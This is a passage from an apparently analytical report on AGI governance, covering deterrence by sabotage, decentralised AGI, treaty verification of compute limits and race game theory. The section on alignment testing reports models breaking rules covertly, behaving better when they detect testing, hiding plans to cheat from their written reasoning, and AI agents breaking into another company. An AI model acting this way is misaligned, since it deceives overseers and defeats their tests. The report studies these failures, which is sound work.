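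Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedents show only that such measures are possible, not that they work. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in a country that does have them could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

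They answer that one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the threat of force has to be credible even against a government that thinks its project is safe. This is consistent with their view of the risk, which the government facing attack would probably not share. They would rather persuade countries to join than attack them, so they offer members access to AI chips that outsiders could not buy. The other two texts have no clause on force, so their members would have to rely on diplomacy and ordinary sanctions if a country stayed out and kept training.

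## The case against global institutions for AGI

People who oppose global institutions for AGI agree on little else. Ben Goertzel wants AGI to have no owner. Some want the United States and its allies to build it first, and others expect rival governments to hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Free-market economists doubt that any government knows enough to regulate AGI and fear what a world regulator might become.

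### AGI with no owner

Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, thinks AGI would be most dangerous if a single company or government controlled it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on the largest models, Goertzel (2023), in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, urged developers to open AI up instead. He also opposes state ownership. Miller (2026) reports in *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies* that after Senator Bernie Sanders argued for government control of the major AI companies, Goertzel replied that AGI should come from collaborative, open-source work.

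SingularityNET is his attempt to make this possible. In a profile copied by LittleSis, a database of influential people, he calls it "a decentralized open market for AIs". It works roughly like this:

1. A developer runs an AI program on their own or rented computers and lists it in a public registry. The registry uses a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single company controls it.
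2. Customers find the program there and pay to use it with digital tokens.
3. A customer can also be another AI program. For example, a program that summarises Korean videos could pay one program to transcribe the speech and another to translate it.

Goertzel hopes that AGI will emerge as more programs combine in this way. If it did, no government or company could quietly redirect it or keep its benefits for itself, and outsiders could examine any code that developers published. He would like AGI to spread as the internet or Linux did, according to TWIML AI's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023). In the Millennium Project's survey, 45% of raters expected decentralised AGI to be an effective model. So far, though, the most capable systems have come from single companies that train very large models.

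The internet is also an awkward example, because Goertzel admits in Digital Money Box's *'In '93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized'* that he did not foresee how far Google, Facebook and Tencent would centralise it. In City AM's *Dr Ben Goertzel*, he explains that a few players can come to dominate even a fair market, because those with more money can survive losses and so take larger risks. If two people start with $90 and $10 and bet $1 at a time on a fair coin until one of them has everything, the richer player wins nine times out of ten. A market for AI programs could become concentrated for the same reason.

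It is also unclear who would be held responsible for harm. Suppose a customer's AI agent pays for five programs from different developers and uses them together to break into a hospital's computers. The customer might be anonymous, or might never have asked for an attack. Each developer could argue that their program worked properly. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software from December 2026, but exempt free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

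Courts can sometimes act even when there is no company to sue. In 2023 a US court ordered Ooki DAO, a trading platform that its token holders ran by vote, to pay about $640,000 and shut down its website. But a fine would do little after an irreversible accident, and nobody can switch off the whole of a network that has no owner. Developers could withdraw their own programs, but other people could keep running copies of any with public code.

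Bengio says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with stakes this high, people need very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. Nobody has that kind of evidence for the safety of an AGI that emerged from a market. Decentralisation is a better answer to the concentration of power than to the loss of control.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

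In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain one another without a world agency. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state with the only superintelligence could overpower even its nuclear-armed rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete. If every state expected this, none would try to build a superintelligence alone. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

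A state would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. To keep this from escalating out of control, governments would tell one another what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and develop ways to inspect them.

Threatening governments does not stop terrorists, so the strategy also calls for controls on advanced chips and better protection against model theft. That protection partly conflicts with MAIM, because security that keeps out criminals also makes it harder for a rival's spies to see what is happening. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a defender of MAIM wrote that stealing a model is arguably sabotage too, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

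Past sabotage of nuclear programmes does not show what would happen if the United States and China attacked each other's data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States.

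*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table pairs each condition with an objection and a possible answer.

| Condition | Objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line | AI improves gradually, and better coding models also speed up AI research | Draw the line at AI research that runs without people |
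| Rivals can monitor the line | A better algorithm may leave few visible signs | Add inspections to spying |
| States can communicate the line clearly | The boundary with ordinary AI research is vague | Some ambiguity is acceptable, and talks can reduce it |
| The attacker is able to carry out the threat | Developers can restore a saved model or use other data centres | Large data centres are hard to hide, and chip supply is fragile |
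| The attacker is willing to carry it out | An attack could lead to nuclear war | Domination by a rival might seem worse |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | A delay costs little compared with world dominance | Wider attacks, and defences against them, cost much more |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | Fear of losing could make leaders reckless | Leaders often avoid large risks |

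The sixth condition is especially hard to meet. As the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project rivals destroy, so it may as well try. Let V be the value of winning and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. Let c be the extra cost of a failed attempt, compared with giving up voluntarily. Deterrence works only if

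s × c > (1 − s) × V.

The threat of sabotage never deters without an extra penalty, c. If sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, c must be more than a ninth of the prize, V. If it succeeds half the time, c must be greater than V. When the prize is world dominance, only an enormous penalty would be enough, and threatening one would risk a much wider war.

Sabotage may also be unreliable. MIRI notes that even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept making progress.

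Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threats would be useful even if they did not stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend money on defences and might avoid the riskiest methods. They also doubt that any government would continue regardless of the consequences. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but a slower race could still end in superintelligence.

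Another problem is that a country's progress in AI is hard to observe. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips, computing power and data centres reveal only part of that progress, because new algorithms matter too. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that it had built relatively cheaply.

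False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5% of large AI projects are real attempts at superintelligence, and spies correctly identify 90% of those but also raise the alarm over 10% of harmless projects. The share of alarms that are correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

About two in three attacks based on these alarms would hit a harmless project. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real attempts are rare. Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, since a fast breakthrough could leave no time to respond.

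Nuclear deterrence avoids some of this because it relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the value that victory must have before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If π is 0.1, D is 1,000 and I is 10, victory must be worth more than 9,100. The more destructive retaliation would be, the more reason there is to wait. In an AGI race, the paper argues, the loser could not retaliate against a winner with an aligned AGI. If the winner lost control, the loser would suffer too, so holding back would not keep it safe.

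Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on stopping a project early, not on retaliation. That removes the need to survive a first strike but makes it even more important to know when to attack. Some physical defences could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but warns that if projects could resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

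MIRI would set the red line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them for frontier development. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily, but people would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI. An early red line also matters because threats would probably not work on an AI that had escaped human control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that such a system might not fear sanctions or retaliation.

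Two of these RAND critics, Mueller and Mazarr, prefer preparation to threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI infrastructure more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled military attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends promising not to attack a rival's AI projects. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when a country must attack or submit. Resilience may not be enough if he is wrong.

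### A democratic lead

Some writers prefer an American or allied lead because they fear that other countries would cheat on a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an AGI treaty would be unstable because breaking it could bring a decisive advantage. A nuclear power with thousands of warheads gains little by hiding ten more, but a country that secretly kept developing AI until it reached superintelligence might gain permanent dominance.

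A treaty could restrain democracies more than dictatorships, because journalists, courts and employees are more likely to expose violations in an open society. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran a large secret weapons programme. A lead in AGI development could also allow more time for safety work. If the nearest rival were a year behind, a careful developer could spend several months on tests and still be ahead. An allied partnership of the kind Belfield proposed could share this lead among several democracies.

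In Wildeford and Delaney's account, the United States could pursue this strategy by hiding the state of its AI projects, protecting them from attack and threatening massive retaliation against sabotage. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. They also think MAIM might give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, which this strategy would preserve. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a milder policy that would also use deterrence to protect leading AI projects, rather than to threaten them as MAIM would. The United States would threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences for stealing models or attacking its AI infrastructure.

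The best reply is that a large lead could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments might fear an American AGI would threaten their countries' survival, and attack while they still could, even if nobody knew whether AGI would give the United States that kind of advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises would reassure Russia, and note that even allies would be threatened if the United States lost control of its AGI.

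A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time to make AGI safer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. A developer that expected to lose its lead soon would be tempted to hurry. Building AGI in a democracy also doesn't guarantee democratic control of it, since AGI could help a government or company escape the courts and voters that now restrain it.

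Winning the race may matter less than the national-lead argument assumes. A July 2026 RAND analysis suggests that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if they cope better with its risks. But they could not do so if the first AGI gave lasting dominance, as Aschenbrenner expects.

### The knowledge objection

The case against central planning comes from the Austrian school of economics. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners cannot compare different uses of resources without market prices. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local, constantly changing and spread among millions of people, so no central office can collect it all.

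A September 2026 essay in the newsletter kolaking applies these arguments to the UN. It argues that entrepreneurs will learn to manage AI by making small mistakes at their own expense, while a global regulator could impose one large mistake on everyone. It also argues that AI changes faster than committees can work, cites the World Health Organization's slow response to Covid-19, and questions why governments that own almost no AI computers should help write the rules.

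AGI proposals provide some evidence for the knowledge objection. Their compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, and nobody can yet define a test that proves a system safe. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building it first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he concludes that a ban would require an official institution to build the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball expects any concrete version of the ban to be much less pleasant to sign. Ball has a point, since the MAGIC proposal and Miotti's draft treaty both include an institution to build the technology.

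Still, a safety rule requires much less knowledge than an economic plan. A regulator can ban a dangerous experiment without knowing what companies should make instead. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself accepted limits on poisonous substances and recognised that prices do not prevent harms to other people, such as factory smoke. He also favoured an international authority that could stop states from harming their neighbours, provided it could not direct their economies.

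The same distinction weakens the essay's argument about mistakes that do little harm. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. If an AGI accident killed millions, the developer could not pay for the harm. If the accident ended human control, no market would remain to correct the error.

### The fear of a global tyranny

An institution that knew enough to stop AGI might still be too powerful. Citing Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, kolaking argues that governments do not give up such systems once they have built them. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues more carefully that dictatorships have struggled to last partly because their people and leaders could see freer, richer countries elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, so it might last much longer.

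An AGI inspectorate would not have to be a world government. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades while its members have kept their own armies and courts. Inspectors who visited only large data centres would have little reason to watch ordinary people.

That reassurance may not last, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 advanced chips without registering them. If the computing power needed fell tenfold every two years, as in estimates cited by Ho and colleagues, a training run that now needs all 16 chips would need less than a fifth of one chip after four years. Inspectors would then have to watch small offices and homes, or governments would have to restrict research into better algorithms.

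The fear of tyranny is therefore a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one against inspecting large data centres. There is a similar danger that, without global institutions to restrain it, the first company or government to control AGI might dominate everyone else.

### Agreements the opponents would still need

| View | What it rejects | What it could accept or would need |
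|---|---|---|
| Decentralised AGI | Control by one company, state or world agency | Light regulation and shared technical standards |
| Deterrence | Reliance on a central agency or voluntary pauses | Red lines, inspections and enforceable agreements |
| National or allied lead | Limits that rivals could secretly break | Allied export controls, crisis communication and limits on sabotage |
| Distrust of central planning | In the kolaking version, any AI treaty | Markets, though Hayek also accepted international limits on harm |

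Only kolaking comes close to rejecting all international rules for AI. The others mainly reject a central body or rules that rivals could easily break.

Deterrence cannot work if governments do not know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to begin with somewhat ambiguous red lines and clarify them through talks. Later, inspections could support enforceable treaties. A country that leads in AGI would also have to talk to its rivals, if only to convince them that it did not plan to destroy them. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI projects and work together to stop terrorists from making biological weapons with AI. The Trump administration rejects global control of AI, but agreements between two governments would not require a world agency.

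The Cold War followed this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, which kept each side vulnerable to the other's missiles. MAIM might need a similar agreement to leave data centres open to attack. But the United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty in 2002 because it wanted protection from smaller states, and a government might likewise refuse to leave its data centres exposed to terrorists or other countries.

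## Can compliance with an AGI agreement be checked?

Nearly every agreement described so far depends on governments being able to check whether others comply. Even rivals that threaten sabotage need to know what the others are doing. Arms-control experts call this checking verification, and it involves two tasks. One is to check conduct, such as how many chips a country has and whether anyone there has trained a model above a limit. The other is to check safety, meaning whether an AI system will behave as its developer says it will.

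Proposals often merge checking compliance with checking safety. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board whose definition of verification covers how developers train a system, what it can do and "whether safety testing has been properly conducted". Inspectors could confirm that Halden, the imaginary company from the licensing example, ran every test the law requires, yet its AGI could still be dangerous if the tests were poor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate the two tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that proof that a model stayed below a compute limit does not show that the limit makes anyone safer.

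### Why large training runs are hard to hide

People can copy an algorithm or a data set without leaving much trace, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

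Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but located sites housing only 15% of the total (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI used public information and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better.

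Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. A group of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the result is plausible because a thousand chips need only the kind of cooling unit that hotels and supermarkets have, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container.

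The table shows how quickly hidden groups of chips could reach two of the proposed treaty limits, assuming as before that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

| Hidden chips | Visibility from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Usually visible unless the owner disguises it | 28 hours | 3 years |
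| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites could help a great deal in checking compliance with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a secret project would need either a conspicuous site or several years to exceed it. They are much less useful for the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MAGIC and in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a group of chips too small to notice could exceed that limit in under two weeks. A low limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but it works only if governments keep track of nearly every advanced chip.

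A government could also hide a large site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that it might build underground, release the site's heat into a large body of water or put the data centre inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### The main methods and how ready they are

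Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods for checking compliance by whose cooperation each one needs. A government can use satellites, energy data, customs records, bank records and whistleblowers without the suspected country's permission. It needs that country's consent to inspect data centres, chip factories or developers. Having chips do the tracking and reporting requires an agreement on how manufacturers build them.

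The readiness estimates in the next table come mainly from Scher and Thiergart and from Ansari (2026), who rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it is | Under a year | Nobody has tracked the millions of chips already in use |
| Site inspection | Whether the registered chips are there | Available now | The host country has to let inspectors in |
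| Satellite and power monitoring | Where large data centres are | Available now | Small or disguised sites |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location, or how much it computes | Two to four years for location, more than five for widespread metering | Tampering |
| Training records | What a known data centre computed | Needs research and a data centre that both sides trust | Forged records and leaked secrets |
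| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Available now | A small, loyal staff may keep quiet |

A registry and site inspections work best together. Owners report each chip's identity and location, inspectors count a random sample, and cameras show whether anyone removes chips between visits. This resembles nuclear inspection, except that a chip's presence reveals little about its use.

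Power data have a similar limitation. They can reveal a large, steady load, but a weather simulation or a cryptocurrency mine may produce one too. Ansari reports that, with cooperative users, programs can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and other measurements. Nobody has systematically tested the programs against people trying to fool them.

Whistleblowers need no new technology and can report things that satellites would not detect. In 2016, three insiders exposed the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the insiders later shared $83 million in rewards. A state with a secret AGI project could stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews. Interviews help only if inspectors can meet the right people and those people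 dare to talk.

To prove its location, a chip could answer a coded message from a server whose position is known. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could make a different device answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing such checks for export controls first, which would test them before a treaty relied on them.

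Metering how much a chip computes is further away. Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Nvidia's H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the counts. The nearest precedent that Wasil and colleagues found is Nvidia graphics cards from 2021 that detected and restricted mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the restriction from one model, and users later found ways around it on others. A government would have far more money and expertise for evasion than those users had.

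### Why the main studies seem to disagree

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) seem more pessimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

Much of the disagreement is about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and let inspectors make up for missing technology by entering buildings, installing cameras and counting chips. They acknowledge that most of the methods they studied need years of development. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work without exposing it. They also assume rapid progress in algorithms and efficient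 training across scattered data centres. Their bleak assessment of what is possible today therefore applies to verification that is robust and politically acceptable, while rough, intrusive checks could start sooner.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors for power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the first three until research advances. Their plan also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it does not solve the problem of small groups of chips.

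How well compliance can be checked also depends on what states promise. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify an agreement to pool resources, as CERN's members do, because the members of a shared institution can see what it is doing. But they expect only limited verification of AI weapons, even after five years of work.

These studies are not fully independent of one another. Aaron Scher contributed to the Harack report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and Baker's. More importantly, nobody has tested a complete verification system against a government that was trying to cheat.

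### Checking a training run without exposing secrets

Inspection can make a country less secure by exposing a developer's code and model weights, which are valuable to competitors and foreign armies. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may one day guard code and weights as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. A government might therefore refuse inspection even if it was obeying the treaty.

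One proposed answer is to repeat part of the training in a neutral place. For a Halden data centre with 10,000 chips, it would work roughly like this:

1. Halden records every job and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which would expose any later change without revealing the model.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random.
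3. A data centre that both sides trust repeats the computation for those intervals and checks that each saved copy leads to the next.
4. The trusted data centre reports only whether the results match.
5. Inspectors add up the computing time that the confirmed jobs explain and compare it with what the chips could have done.

Random checks are efficient. If Halden had falsified 1% of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one of them with 300 checks would be about

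1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The last step is less forgiving. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million hours of computing. If inspectors could not explain 5% of it, the missing 360,000 hours would be enough for

360,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which exceeds the lower treaty limit. Against a limit of 10²⁷, the same gap would matter very little.

Governments would first have to build a data centre that both sides trusted, and each would worry that the other had hidden a spying device in it. Researchers also still need reliable tests for code and data designed to hide something when only part of a computation is rerun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust. This could produce evidence of what known chips did, but it does not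 help inspectors find hidden ones.

Another option, which avoids code altogether, is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering users' text questions requires much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, then check the cables and watch them with cameras. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best methods if governments need something soon. It would restrict some legitimate uses, such as making videos, and would fail if developers learned to train with much less communication.

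Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets. If these tools are not ready in time, the simplest measure to verify is switching the chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre draws no power, but its owners lose all use of it.

### How a fixed compute limit erodes

A limit on training compute becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years developers can do with the same compute what would take gᵗ times as much today. The table shows the effect after three years.

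| Yearly gain in efficiency | The same compute does the work of | A 10²⁴ limit would have to fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16 times | 4,096 times as much | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

In the last row, a single H100 could reach the new limit in about three days, and no inspection agency could monitor every chip of that kind.

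Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of about 3 times based on models released between 2012 and 2023. The newer estimate is higher partly because it includes improvements that developers make after the main training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3 times, but for the cost of running models rather than training them.

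At 60 times a year, a three-year-old limit would allow the equivalent of 216,000 times as much compute, so the range from 3 to 60 leaves open whether the problem is manageable or would make a treaty useless. The evidence is thin. To check its own estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits trends to groups of similarly capable models, some of which may contain only three qualifying models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests much of the progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms.

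A treaty could itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a new model design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data may explain most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more as training runs grow, so developers might gain much less from such methods if a treaty stopped that growth. Past rates could then overstate the erosion under a cap, although developers would also have a stronger incentive to find methods that worked below it.

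Governments could restrict research into better algorithms, as Scher's treaty would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes two features that make such research easier to monitor: researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the field. These features would help less if small experiments were enough or AI systems did the research.

Chips create a related problem, because countries may keep buying them during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which growing stocks of compute let a cheater reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving other countries less time to respond. Inspectors would then need to detect violations faster every year, even if algorithms did not improve.

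### Scattered training and compute after training

Even without better algorithms, developers could also avoid a limit by spreading a training run across several data centres that each looked too small to matter. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, but Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might combine sites with about 5,000 chips each for a large run. Inspectors would have to add up computing across sites and owners, which again requires a good chip registry.

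Compute used after the main training run creates another gap. A developer can let a model compute longer before it replies, train it further, or use its answers to train a new model. Regulators could count the extra training and the compute used to produce those answers, but the compute for running a model has no natural total because a useful product may run for years.

Checking how people run a model is also harder than checking one training run, because inspectors would miss any stolen or undeclared copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre. That may work for a new secret model, but it is too late for models that developers have already released openly.

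### Why passing a test does not prove alignment

Suppose Halden gives its AGI 10,000 test tasks and it never behaves dangerously. If the tasks are a random sample of real use, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3 / 10,000 = 0.03%.

That still allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million daily uses. This might be tolerable for an ordinary product, but a single failure of an AGI could be very serious. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

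That assumption has become less safe. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and it broke fewer rules when it believed it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model behaving better when it thought it was being observed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also appear to have known about their test, since they showed interest in how it was scored.

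Examiners can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it does not reliably show what a model will do. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Also in 2025, Anthropic put hints in questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using them only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning can still expose bad behaviour, but the absence of such evidence does not prove that a model has good intentions.

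Better inspection of conduct would solve only part of this problem. Secure hardware could eventually stop Halden from swapping models by confirming that the model it sells is the one it submitted for testing, but it could not show that the tests measure the right things. Scher and Thiergart think that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems, because the science of testing is so young.

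A certifier could truthfully certify that a particular model passed particular tests on a particular date, but not that an AGI is aligned. Audit software inside the AGI would have the same problem, because someone would have to know which behaviour should trigger an alarm.

### Which promises governments could verify today

| Design | Promises they could check now | Promises they could not yet check |
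|---|---|---|
| UN certification of licences | A country has a licensing law and a working regulator | A licensed AGI is aligned |
| Certification backed by trade penalties | Registered chips are in declared data centres | No product from an uncertified country depends on its AI |
| Joint AGI project | Members contribute the promised money, staff and chips | No member has a hidden rival project |
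| Ban above a compute limit | Selected large data centres are switched off | Small or scattered groups of chips stay below the limit |
| Conditional treaty | Auditors ran the agreed tests | The remaining risk is acceptable |
| Deterrence | Nobody is openly building a very large data centre | No rival is close to a breakthrough in algorithms |

Checking the promises in the middle column requires governments to grant the necessary access. These promises mostly concern things inspectors can see or count. Compliance is easier to check within a joint project because its members work in the same buildings, but the project still needs outside inspections for everything beyond those buildings.

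Inspectors can more easily verify that large-scale computing has stopped completely than that it is continuing safely. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require them to distinguish permitted use of existing models from forbidden training on the same chips. Today they could do so only with intrusive access or strict limits on the connections between chips.

Governments that wanted to begin now could promise to register new chips and open their largest data centres to inspectors. These measures would stop the number of untracked chips from growing, and a later treaty with a low compute limit could not work without them. They would not prove that any AGI was safe or expose every small project.

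## Would the leading states and companies agree?

An agreement to limit AGI would have to include at least the United States and China, which house most of the world's AI computing power. Both governments say that people must stay in control of AI, but neither has publicly offered to limit what its own developers train.

### Why two states might race against their own interests

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back. The table gives A's result first and B's second, in invented units.

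| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true of B, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table leaves out the danger of racing. Let p be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe, such as an AGI that nobody can control, and let L be what each state would then lose. Both states bear the expected loss, pL, whenever either races.

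| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −pL, 4 − pL |
| A races | 4 − pL, −pL | 1 − pL, 1 − pL |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 − pL by racing. Holding back is better if

3 > 4 − pL, which means pL > 1.

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, L would have to be more than ten times what a state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

If B races, A gets −pL by holding back and 1 − pL by racing. Racing is better by 1 however bad the catastrophe would be, because B has already created the danger. So when pL is above 1, it is stable for both states to hold back and also stable for both to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each state will hold back only if it is confident that the other will.

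How confident it has to be depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. If A believes that B will hold back with probability q, A expects 3q − (1 − q)pL from holding back and 3q + 1 − pL from racing. Holding back is better if

q × pL > 1.

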